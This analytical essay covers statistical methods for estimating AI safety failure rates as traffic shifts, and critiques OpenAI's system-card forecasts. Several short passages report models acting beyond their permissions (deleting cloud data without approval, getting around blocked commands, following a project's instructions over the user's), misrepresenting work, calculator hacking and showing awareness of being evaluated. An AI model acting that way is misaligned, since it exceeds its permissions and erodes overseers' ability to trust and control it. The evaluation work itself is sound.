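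The rolling result is only "about" 69.45 because failures are rare. With 100,000 graded responses, its standard error is about 8.

### What frozen items are good for

A frozen set can still rank models long after it stops reflecting current conditions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, uses questions chosen so that the models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Seven weeks later, only 29 of the 108 models on its public board were in that band, and 22 were above it. But scores ranged from 0% to 91.6%, so the test still separated strong models from weak ones. Similarly, a frozen safety test can show which of two models handles March's attacks better, though the ranking may differ for September's attacks.

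Keeping a test frozen takes care, especially when it tests agents, because the software around each task is part of the test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, allows comparisons only within one official release, since changing a task, a website or a machine image can alter the scores. Fixes go into a new release, and the old one stays unchanged. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrected a 2024 test of workplace tasks, and GPT-4's score rose from 49% on the original to 57% on the corrected version. Comparing a newer model's score on the corrected version with GPT-4's score on the original would credit the newer model with eight points that came from the corrections.

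### New weights can change which model wins

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) states the two conditions that reweighting needs. Every kind of request in real use must also appear in the test, and the model must do as well on each kind in the test as it does in real use. The paper also shows how to combine a few trusted labels with cheap signals collected for every item, such as another model's grades. In its experiments, this made estimates for individual categories between 2.7 and 11 times as efficient. For estimates weighted to real traffic, the paper gives formulas and theory but no experiments.

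Which of two models looks safer can depend on the weights. Suppose that, per 100,000 requests of each type, the assistant now fails on 10 everyday, 400 sensitive and 8,000 attack requests, while a rival fails on 10, 250 and 9,000. The assistant is slightly better with the old weights, at 59.7 failures per 100,000 requests overall against 60.95, but the rival is better with the new weights, at 66.95 against 69.45.

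Rankings changed in a similar way in *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which tests how well language models find illicit transactions. Illicit transactions make up a far larger share of the compact test set than of the full data, where they are 0.12%. After the results were reweighted to match the full data, a different model came first on one of the two datasets, where the rank correlation between the old and new orders was only 0.64. On the other dataset it was 0.94. The paper presents these orders as descriptive, because they don't establish how the models would rank in the wider population.

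### Effective sample size

Heavy reweighting makes a large test set behave like a small one, because a few items end up determining the result. The usual measure is Kish's effective sample size. If each item counts with weight *v*,

effective sample size = (Σv)²/Σv²

When all items have equal weight, the effective sample size equals the number of items. Suppose a test set of 1,000 items has 100 everyday requests, 300 sensitive ones and 600 attacks, and the evaluator reweights it to traffic that is 94.5% everyday, 5% sensitive and 0.5% attacks. The effective sample size falls to about 112 because nearly all the weight is on the 100 everyday requests. A single failure among them would add 945 failures per 100,000 requests to the estimated rate.

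Most reweighting is milder than this. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) reweighted test questions in 120 pairwise comparisons of language models, and the median effective sample size was 90% of the actual sample size. It was below 50% in five comparisons and 14% in the worst.

For safety rates, Kish's formula can also greatly overstate the effective sample size, because it treats every item as equally noisy. Suppose a frozen set has 100,000 items in the original proportions, including 500 attacks. Attacks then triple to 1.5% of traffic, and the share of everyday requests falls by the same amount. The formula gives an effective sample size of 98,000, which suggests that reweighting has lost almost no precision. But at the original failure rates, the standard error of R is 13.9 per 100,000, compared with 8.9 for a fresh sample of the same size. The old set is only as precise as about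 41,000 fresh items, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 attacks. The evaluator should therefore calculate the standard error of R directly. Including 5,000 attacks in the frozen set would reduce their contribution to the standard error from about 13 to about 4 per 100,000.

Poor overlap between the old and new requests makes the problem worse. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which predicts scores on one set of prompts from results on another, recommends adding more varied prompts to the original set when the two differ too much. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also monitors effective sample size, and it sets aside some trusted labels in each new setting to check whether the old relationships still hold. An evaluator who reweights could do the same by grading a few hundred recent responses in the categories that contribute most to R.

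### How wrong old weights can be

If the evaluator replaces the items in every category with recent ones but keeps the old proportions, the result reflects the attackers' improvement but not the growth in sensitive requests. The result is 59.7 instead of 69.45, so the old weights cause an error of 9.75.

An evaluator who knows only how far the mix has moved can still put a limit on this error. The total variation distance between two mixes, δ, is the share of traffic that would have to change category to turn one into the other:

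δ = ½ Σ |w₁ − w₀|

Here it is 2.5%, since everyday requests lost 2.5 points and sensitive requests gained them. The error is the sum of (w₁ − w₀)·r over all categories, where r is the current failure rate. The categories that grew gained δ in total, and those that shrank lost δ in total. The error therefore equals δ times the difference between the average failure rate where traffic arrived and the average failure rate where it left. That difference can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest category rates, so

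|error| ≤ δ × (highest rate − lowest rate)

For the imaginary assistant, the limit is 0.025 × (8,000 − 10), or about 200 per 100,000, which is roughly 20 times the true error.

The limit is safe because it assumes the worst case, in which the 2.5 points of traffic move from everyday requests to attacks and the error is exactly 199.75. It is loose because the traffic actually moved to sensitive requests, where the failure rate is only 390 higher than for everyday requests, so the error was 0.025 × 390 = 9.75. To guarantee an error below 5 without knowing where traffic had moved, the evaluator would have to show that no more than about 0.06% of it had moved.

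The limit becomes much more useful if the developer reports attacks separately. That leaves only everyday and sensitive requests, so the gap in failure rates falls to 390 and the limit is about 9.8 per 100,000 ordinary requests. With two categories the limit is exact, because traffic can only have moved from one to the other.

None of this accounts for the error from using old failure rates. An evaluator who also kept the original test results would underestimate the failure rate by a further 20 per 100,000 because the attackers had improved, however small δ was.

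### A feature that nobody has tested

Suppose the developer then launches an agent feature that takes 10% of traffic, reducing every other category's share proportionally. The existing categories now contribute 0.9 × 69.45, or 62.5, failures per 100,000 requests. If the agent fails on 0 to 1,000 of every 100,000 requests it handles, it adds 0 to 100, so the total is between 62.5 and 162.5.

The evaluator also needs evidence for the ceiling of 1,000, because without a ceiling the range would extend to about 10,000. If the evaluator grades 300 typical agent responses and finds no failures, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, which gives the ceiling of 1,000. If 3,000 responses contained no failures, the ceiling would be 100 and the total would lie between 62.5 and 72.5. A small test of a new feature can reduce the uncertainty in R far more than thousands of extra everyday items.

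OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Its tasks were untested and differed from earlier ones largely in their length. Earlier models would stop at the limits of their environment, but this one often kept trying. In one case it posted results publicly because it followed a public project's instructions instead of its user's. The company's existing tests had not caught these failures. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole task, and then restored limited access.

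Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, it fails on about 0.1% of ten-step tasks and 9.5% of thousand-step tasks. This assumes every step is equally risky. The real increase may be steeper, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks.

A topic classifier would put a ten-minute coding job and a ten-hour one in the same category, so the measured uncovered share would be zero. Evaluators of agents therefore need to categorize tasks by length as well as topic. Even a rolling sample would have been little help before this model's first use, because it would have come from older models' traffic, and people could not yet give those models such long tasks. OpenAI got its first examples of these tasks through a limited release.

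OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that tests should match the length of real tasks. It says that improving its models' performance on the tests built from incidents made them safer in real use, though it gives no figures. Those tests are hard cases, so their failure rates can't go into R until someone measures how often similar situations arise. Rerunning a long task may not reproduce the original failure, because of randomness and gaps in the reconstruction, so the evaluator has to run each test several times.

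### How price statisticians update their weights

Statistical offices face the same choice between fixed and moving weights. A consumer price index averages the price changes of many goods, weighted by each good's share of household spending. A fixed-basket index is calculated from the same quantities and new prices, just as the evaluator's 59.7 was calculated from old weights and new failure rates.

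A fixed basket of individual products quickly stops matching what people buy. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2025), in *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data*, studied household purchases of food, drink and household supplies from 2012 to 2019. By the final month, only 32% of spending was on products that people had also bought in the first month. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* says the preferred interval for updating weights is at least once every five years, and many statistical offices now update them every year.

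The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes its history in *Relative Importance and Weight Information for the Consumer Price Indexes*. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) and Italy's statistical office, Istat, describe their latest updates, Istat in *Basket 2026* (2026).

| Index | How often the weights change | Age of the spending data |
|---|---|---|
| US, first 50 years | Every 10 to 15 years | Varied |
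| US, 2002 to 2022 | Every two years | 36 months on average |
| US, since January 2023 | Every year | 24 months on average |
| UK | Every year, with an adjustment for prices in January and again in February | 2026 weights use 2024 spending |
| Italy | 2026 weights provisional at first, then refined | National accounts for 2025, household survey for 2024 |

Weights this old would be useless for attacks on an AI assistant, but they do little harm to a price index. BLS calculated that US prices rose by 0.40% in January 2026 with the old weights and 0.37% with the new ones, although the figure for fruit and vegetables went from 0.73% to 1.01%. The error limit derived above explains why the total barely moved. Moving 5% of spending between the categories BLS lists could change the total by at most a quarter of a percentage point, because their price changes that month ranged only from about −3%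 to 2%, whereas the imaginary assistant's failure rates differ by a factor of 800.

#### Chain drift

A chained index updates the weights much more often. It compares each month only with the month before, using recent weights, and multiplies the monthly changes together. New products can enter as soon as they have prices in two successive months. The drawback is chain drift, a change in the index caused by the multiplication rather than by prices.

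*Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index* gives a simple example. Two goods have equal shares of spending, and their prices alternate between $1 and $2, with one doubling whenever the other halves. The average ratio of new to old prices is ½ × (2 + ½) = 1.25, so the index rises by 25% every month, although both prices return to their starting point every second month. After a year, the index would be more than 14 times its correct value.

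The same thing can happen to a safety figure when attackers respond to a defence. Suppose a filter cuts an attack method's success rate from 20% to 10%, but the developer can apply it to only one of two methods at a time. Attackers use the unfiltered method for 90% of attempts, so 19% of attempts succeed. When the developer moves the filter to the popular method, the success rate weighted by last month's mix of attacks falls to 11%, and a chained index falls by 42%. Attackers then switch methods, 19% of attempts succeed again, and the developer moves the filter back. Once attackers switch back too, everything is as it was at the start, but the chained index has fallen by two thirds. After a year of monthly moves, it would have fallen by 99.9%.

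How much drift occurs depends on what statisticians chain. The BLS study found that drift added only about 0.11% to the measured price change in the official US chained index between 1999 and 2017. Fox and colleagues chained individual products every month and got a 16% fall in prices over eight years, compared with a 2.5% rise from a drift-free method. This happens because people stock up during sales and then buy less at the normal price, so the weights change in response to prices. Drift was worst where products came and went most often, which suggests that an evaluator who must chain should use broad, stable categories.

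ONS reduces drift in its new grocery index by comparing two months through every month in a 25-month window. To compare January with May, for example, it calculates the change from January to March and then from March to May, does the same through each of the other months, and takes the geometric average of the results. The window moves forward a month at a time, and ONS joins each new window to the published series. The joins bring back a little drift, but the moving window lets a product launched in April influence the figure for May.

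An evaluator can usually avoid chaining. R is a level, so a uniform sample of September's responses measures it without reference to August. To measure how much failure rates have changed since March at a fixed mix, the evaluator can compare March and September directly with Kitagawa's method. Chaining is tempting mainly when two models have no test in common.

### Comparing models on different samples

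Suppose the old model scores 69.45 on September's sample and a new model scores 54.45, where higher scores mean more failures. The new model fails 22% less often on the same requests. It would look worse if the evaluator compared its September score only with the old model's March score of 39.7. *“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends linking two versions of a test by running the same models on both. Without that link, it treats the two sets of scores as separate.

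A single model that has taken both tests shows how its own score changed, but not how to convert other models' scores. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined seven AI systems that had taken both versions of a test by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. A system with twice another's score on the first version tended to have about 2.3 times its score on the second. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch of the scale would take 23 to 31 shared systems, if their scores were as noisy and as spread out as those in the two comparisons studied. Few developers have that many models to rerun, so it is safer to test the models that matter on the same sample.

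Shared items can also link two tests. In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues estimate the difficulty of a set of anchor items from the results of reference models. When they add a new dataset, they estimate the difficulty of its items while keeping the earlier values fixed, which puts old and new items on one scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a fixed anchor set in a similar way, and generates new items when a model is too strong or too weak for the anchors to measure it well. These scales are useful for ranking models over time, but they measure ability, and an evaluator would still need traffic weights to turn ability into failures per 100,000 responses.

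### A frozen core beside a rolling sample

An evaluator who uses both a frozen core and a rolling sample can tell whether the model or the traffic has changed. If the old model's result on the core stays at 39.7 while its rolling result rises to 69.45, the traffic has changed. If the new model scores 29.7 on the core and 54.45 on the rolling sample, it handles the old requests better than the old model did, but people now receive more harmful responses than they did in March.

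*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed AI systems by their benefits and costs, recommends testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. It also suggests counting the requests on which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or abstaining. Doing the same for failures can reveal changes that an average hides. If two versions each fail on 40 of the 1,000 items in the persistent set but share only 10 of those failures, their scores are identical even though results have changed on 60 items. Of those, 30 are new failures that someone should review.

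The rolling sample should be a uniform sample of traffic, but the core can contain a much larger share of attacks and sensitive requests than real traffic does. The extra items make changes in these categories easier to detect, and the evaluator can reweight the results to match real traffic. Developers may train a model on the core's items or fix the specific failures it exposes, so a good result on the core alone is weak evidence about new requests.

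The core eventually needs replacing. When price statisticians replace a basket of goods, they collect prices for both the old and new baskets for a period so they can join the two series. An evaluator can similarly run the current models on both the old and new cores before retiring the old one. This takes little work compared with grading the rolling sample, which may need 100,000 responses or more each time.

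### Reporting a range of mixes

A developer who forecasts next quarter's R has no sample of next quarter's traffic, so any single set of weights is a guess. When people can't agree on how to convert costs into benefits, Abbas and colleagues recommend showing results across a range of values, so that readers can see whether the ranking of systems depends on the conversion used. A developer can likewise report R across a range of traffic weights.

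At the current failure rates, if *s* is the share of sensitive requests and *a* is the share of attacks,

R = 10 + 390s + 7,990a

Suppose past traffic and planned launches suggest that sensitive requests will make up 2.5% to 7.5% of traffic and attacks 0.25% to 1%. R then lies between 39.7 and 119.2. The formula is linear, so the evaluator only has to calculate R at the extremes. Attacks account for 60 points of the range and sensitive requests for about 20, so better information about attacks would narrow the range most.

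To compare two models, the evaluator should calculate the range of the difference between their failure rates, because both would face the same traffic. The rival's range is 38.5 to 117.9 failures per 100,000, almost the same as the assistant's, so the separate ranges reveal little about which is safer. The rival's rate minus the assistant's is 1,000a − 150s, where a and s are the shares of attacks and sensitive requests in the traffic. The rival is therefore safer whenever attacks are less than 15% as common as sensitive requests. Across the plausible mixes, it has between 8.75 fewer and 6.25 more failures per 100,000 than the assistant. If one model had a lower failure rate than another in every category, it would be safer under any mix of those categories, however much their ranges overlapped.

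## Publishing a dated figure and checking it later

Anyone who publishes a traffic-weighted rate should give readers enough detail to tell when it has expired, and evaluators enough to measure the same thing again. For the first imaginary assistant, one paragraph would do:

> In a uniform sample of 100,000 responses to chat messages sent between 2 and 15 March, 40 violated the 1 February content policy (95% interval: 29 to 54). The sample leaves out business accounts, API traffic, messages with images, and users who don't share their data. The developer tested model version 3.1 without the product's filters and labelled the responses with version 4 of its grader. The figure expires on 1 June, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its system prompt or its tools, or if attacks exceed 0.625% of traffic. The developer counts attacks every week and will publish a new figure by 1 June.

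The exclusions can change the failure rate substantially. If the excluded messages make up 10% of traffic and fail five times as often as the rest, a published rate of 70 per 100,000 corresponds to a rate for all traffic of 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 350 = 98 per 100,000.

Readers also need to know whether the figure covers the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model itself breaks the rules, and the company expects lower rates in real use because other safeguards stop some of the output. To check such an estimate, an evaluator has to grade the model's output before any filtering.

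The expiry conditions should include numbers. In the same card, OpenAI says it would have investigated further if it had seen "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories, but it doesn't say how much deterioration would have been enough.

### What OpenAI's forecasts disclose

OpenAI piloted these forecasts in March 2026 and continued them in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The next table compares that card's main forecast with those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

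| | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 | Coding tasks of OpenAI employees |
| Dates of the traffic | "Recent" | None | None |
| Stated exclusions | None itemised | Users who don't share data, multimodal conversations | Tasks with no tool call or no recoverable files |
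| Sample size in the text | None | None | 54,218 tasks |
| Uncertainty | Warnings about bias | Simulation error and a significance test | Number of flagged tasks |
| Check of the previous forecast | None | OpenAI considered it infeasible | None |
| Date of the next check | None | None | None |

The missing traffic dates are the easiest gap to fill. OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card on 23 April and the GPT-5.6 card on 9 July, so the July forecast probably used conversations no more than 11 weeks old. But readers can't tell whether the conversations took place in May, when many students were still in class, or during the summer holidays.

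Astra's forecast covers a different product from the July forecasts. OpenAI says the results are more useful for judging risk inside the company than for measuring the safety of public use. The card's chapters on safety and alignment contain no forecast for ChatGPT traffic and no report on how the July forecasts turned out.

#### What the 1.2× measures

In July, OpenAI reported a median error of 1.2× for disallowed content. It got this figure by comparing GPT-5.5's simulated failure rates on that model's past conversations with its real failure rates, not by checking the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure therefore leaves out any error from changes in what people ask, and it doesn't show whether the simulation works equally well for the new model. For dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, the median error was 1.5×, and several of the errors were too large for chance to explain easily.

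OpenAI's method for recognising chance errors is useful to anyone who checks a rate. If the simulation contains k₁ failures and the real sample contains k₂, let

k = 1/(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

If the true rates are equal and each sample contains k failures, the multiplicative error will stay below about exp(1.645√(2/k)) nine times out of ten. That limit is 2.1× for 10 failures per sample, 1.26× for 100, and 1.08× for 1,000. An error of 2× is therefore weak evidence of a faulty simulation with 10 failures per sample, but strong evidence with 100.

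#### How certain the predicted changes are

The predicted rise in sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%, passed OpenAI's significance test, but the company set the threshold at 10% and did not correct for testing many kinds of failure. If it tested 20 kinds, as in its earlier study, chance alone could produce about two significant results. The card lists four significant changes: the rise in sexual content, and falls in disallowed mental health responses, concealed uncertainty and misrepresented work.

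Readers would learn more from an interval. If each simulation had 100,000 conversations, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates for sexual content would run from about 0.97 to 2.0, which includes both no change and a doubling. With a million conversations in each, it would run from about 1.25 to 1.57.

OpenAI also reports that it saw no calculator hacking in the GPT-5.6 Sol simulation. This is good news only if the simulation can now reproduce calculator hacking. The GPT-5.4 simulation badly underestimated it, and the text of the July card doesn't report a separate check for it.

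The Astra card reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of the 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. From these counts, a reader can calculate a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% for the 53% fall. OpenAI also disclosed, as a possible weakness, that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Among tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

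### When the measuring instrument changes

Three successive harassment forecasts show how a new measurement tool can hide drift. In March, OpenAI predicted that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. It predicted 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If these numbers were plotted together, harassment would appear to fall by 85% between the last two models.

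The new model probably explains little of that fall. OpenAI ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the July simulation and found no significant difference in harassment between them. The remaining explanations are that OpenAI had changed its simulation pipeline, or that the GPT-5.5 conversations used in July contained fewer requests that lead to harassment than the GPT-5.4 conversations used in April.

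Let A be the old instrument and B the new one, and suppose each measures the same model. The change in the published figure is then

B(July)/A(April) = [B(July)/B(April)] × [B(April)/A(April)]

The first factor is drift and the second is the effect of changing instruments. OpenAI published figures close to B(July) and A(April), but not B(April), the new pipeline's result on April's conversations. The published figures are therefore consistent with no drift (if B(April) was 8.6), a doubling of harassment (if it was 4.3) or a halving (if it was 17.2).

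OpenAI said it didn't check the April forecasts because its pipeline had changed, and that it would prioritize such checks for future cards. A new simulation alone shouldn't prevent a check, because the April forecast predicted what GPT-5.5 would do in real use, and an evaluator can still compare that prediction with real use. The check is impossible only if OpenAI has also changed how it grades or processes real conversations and can no longer do it the old way. OpenAI doesn't say which parts changed. A developer can keep improving its simulation and still check old forecasts, provided it keeps a working copy of the grader that labelled each one.

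#### The same model with two scores

OpenAI's hard-case tests, the Production Benchmarks, have a similar problem. The April and July cards report different results for GPT-5.5. The next table gives failure rates.

| Content | GPT-5.4, both cards | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 2.1% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Hate | 5.7% | 13.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
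| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Gore | 16.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% | 29.2% |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks three times as bad as GPT-5.5 on violent wrongdoing when compared with the April score, but only slightly worse when compared with the July score. On self-harm, which model looks worse depends on which month's score is used.

OpenAI explains part of this. In April it attributed the poor hate score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policy allows. It also warns that it tests the latest version of each older model and that values may vary slightly. But a near-tripling is more than a slight variation, and GPT-5.4's scores are identical in both cards. A later version of GPT-5.5 could account for the difference, but readers can't confirm this because the tables don't list the versions.

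A model name identifies a version less precisely than a version number does. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two October updates involving GPT-6 Luna, which the company had introduced only in September.

Internal coding figures are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI put the rate of serious misbehaviour at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in April, and at 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol in September. Some of that increase is probably real, since the July simulation also found more serious misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. But by September OpenAI had raised the number of categories it tracked from 6 to 11, and it says the severity levels are only similar to those in earlier cards. When it tested GPT-5.6 Sol again in September on 50,319 tasks, for a comparison with GPT-6 Sol, the rate was 0.131%, so the figure barely changed when the method stayed the same.

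### Running two instruments side by side

The overlap that exposes false drift in traffic shares also keeps failure rates comparable. OpenAI did something close to this in September, when it updated five of its alignment tests 19 days after publishing the Astra card. It left the original results in the main text and added results on the new versions for Astra and other models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs on the old version of one test and 7.3% on the new version. Because OpenAI published both results, readers can attribute the higher rate to the updated test rather than to a change in Sol.

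For a traffic-weighted rate, the evaluator would publish two figures for the same sample, such as 56 per 100,000 with the old pipeline and 14 with the new one. The ratio of 4 links the old series to the new one, and the drop from 56 to 14 is due to the change of pipeline. If the new pipeline then gives a rate of 8.6 in July, the further drop from 14 is drift.

Each kind of failure needs its own link between the old and new instruments, and one sample may not be enough to estimate it. If the old grader flagged insults in fiction and the new one didn't, the link for harassment would grow whenever people asked for more fiction. Running both instruments for several weeks, ideally across a model release, would show whether the link is steady.

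The rarer failures are, the more responses the overlap requires. By the formula for chance errors, an evaluator who draws a separate sample for each instrument needs about 110 failures from each to know the link to within a factor of 1.25 with 90% confidence. That takes about 200,000 responses per instrument at a rate of 56 failures per 100,000, and about 1.3 million at 8.6 per 100,000. If only the grader has changed, the evaluator can apply both graders to the same responses and needs far fewer of them, because chance differences between samples no longer matter.

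### Scoring a forecast after release

Once the model is in use, Williams and colleagues score a forecast on three things: whether a new kind of misbehaviour appeared that was not on the list, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rate was to the actual one. The evaluator should choose the main score before seeing the results, because the best forecast can differ from one score to another, as it did for GPT-5.4.

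The baseline for judging the forecast is the previous model's rate. For sexual content, the simulated forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol in July was 70 per 100,000, and GPT-5.5's simulated rate was 50. If GPT-5.5's real rate was also 50, the forecast has a smaller multiplicative error than the baseline whenever GPT-5.6 Sol's real rate is above √(50 × 70), or about 59. At a real rate of 65, the forecast would be off by 1.08× and the baseline by 1.3×. At 55, the forecast would be off by 1.27× and the baseline by 1.1×.

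OpenAI's comparison can produce two different forecasts, so the company should say which one it wants others to score. The first is the simulated rate, 70 per 100,000, and the second is the real rate for the previous model, GPT-5.5, multiplied by the predicted change of 1.4. Suppose the simulation makes every rate 1.5 times too high. GPT-5.5's real rate would then be about 33 and the second forecast about 47, which would be correct, while the first would be too high. Multiplying by the change cancels any error that affects both models equally, which is why OpenAI compares one simulation with another. It doesn't cancel the error when the simulation reproduces a failure well in one model and badly in the other.

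The evaluator also needs enough real conversations to tell the two forecasts apart. If the true rate is either 50 or 70 failures per 100,000 responses, an evaluator who grades 100,000 responses would choose the right forecast about nine times in ten. For a failure fifty times rarer, with rates of 1.0 and 1.4, the evaluator would need to grade five million responses to be as reliable.

There can be little time to collect the conversations needed to check a forecast. On 6 August, four weeks after the July forecast, OpenAI announced in an addendum, *GPT-5.6* (2026), that it was replacing the Sol model in ChatGPT with an updated version. Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. An evaluator who skipped the first week, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4, would have three weeks of ordinary chat to check. Conversations with the August version can't test the July forecast, and the addendum has no new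 traffic forecast.

A developer can check earlier by running a live experiment, which gives the new model to some users before everyone else. On difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of Sol failed 9.9% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the latest GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses during its online experiments, and said it would keep monitoring after launch to investigate the disparity. It gave no rates or sample sizes for those experiments. If each group had only about ten bad responses, even a doubling of the rate could have looked like chance.

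After the GPT-5.4 study, the closest thing to a published check of a 2026 forecast concerns coding work by OpenAI's own staff. In July, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in this work. When OpenAI monitored actual internal use, it reported increases "of similar magnitude." Readers could score the forecast if OpenAI published the predicted and observed increases, with the number of tasks behind each.
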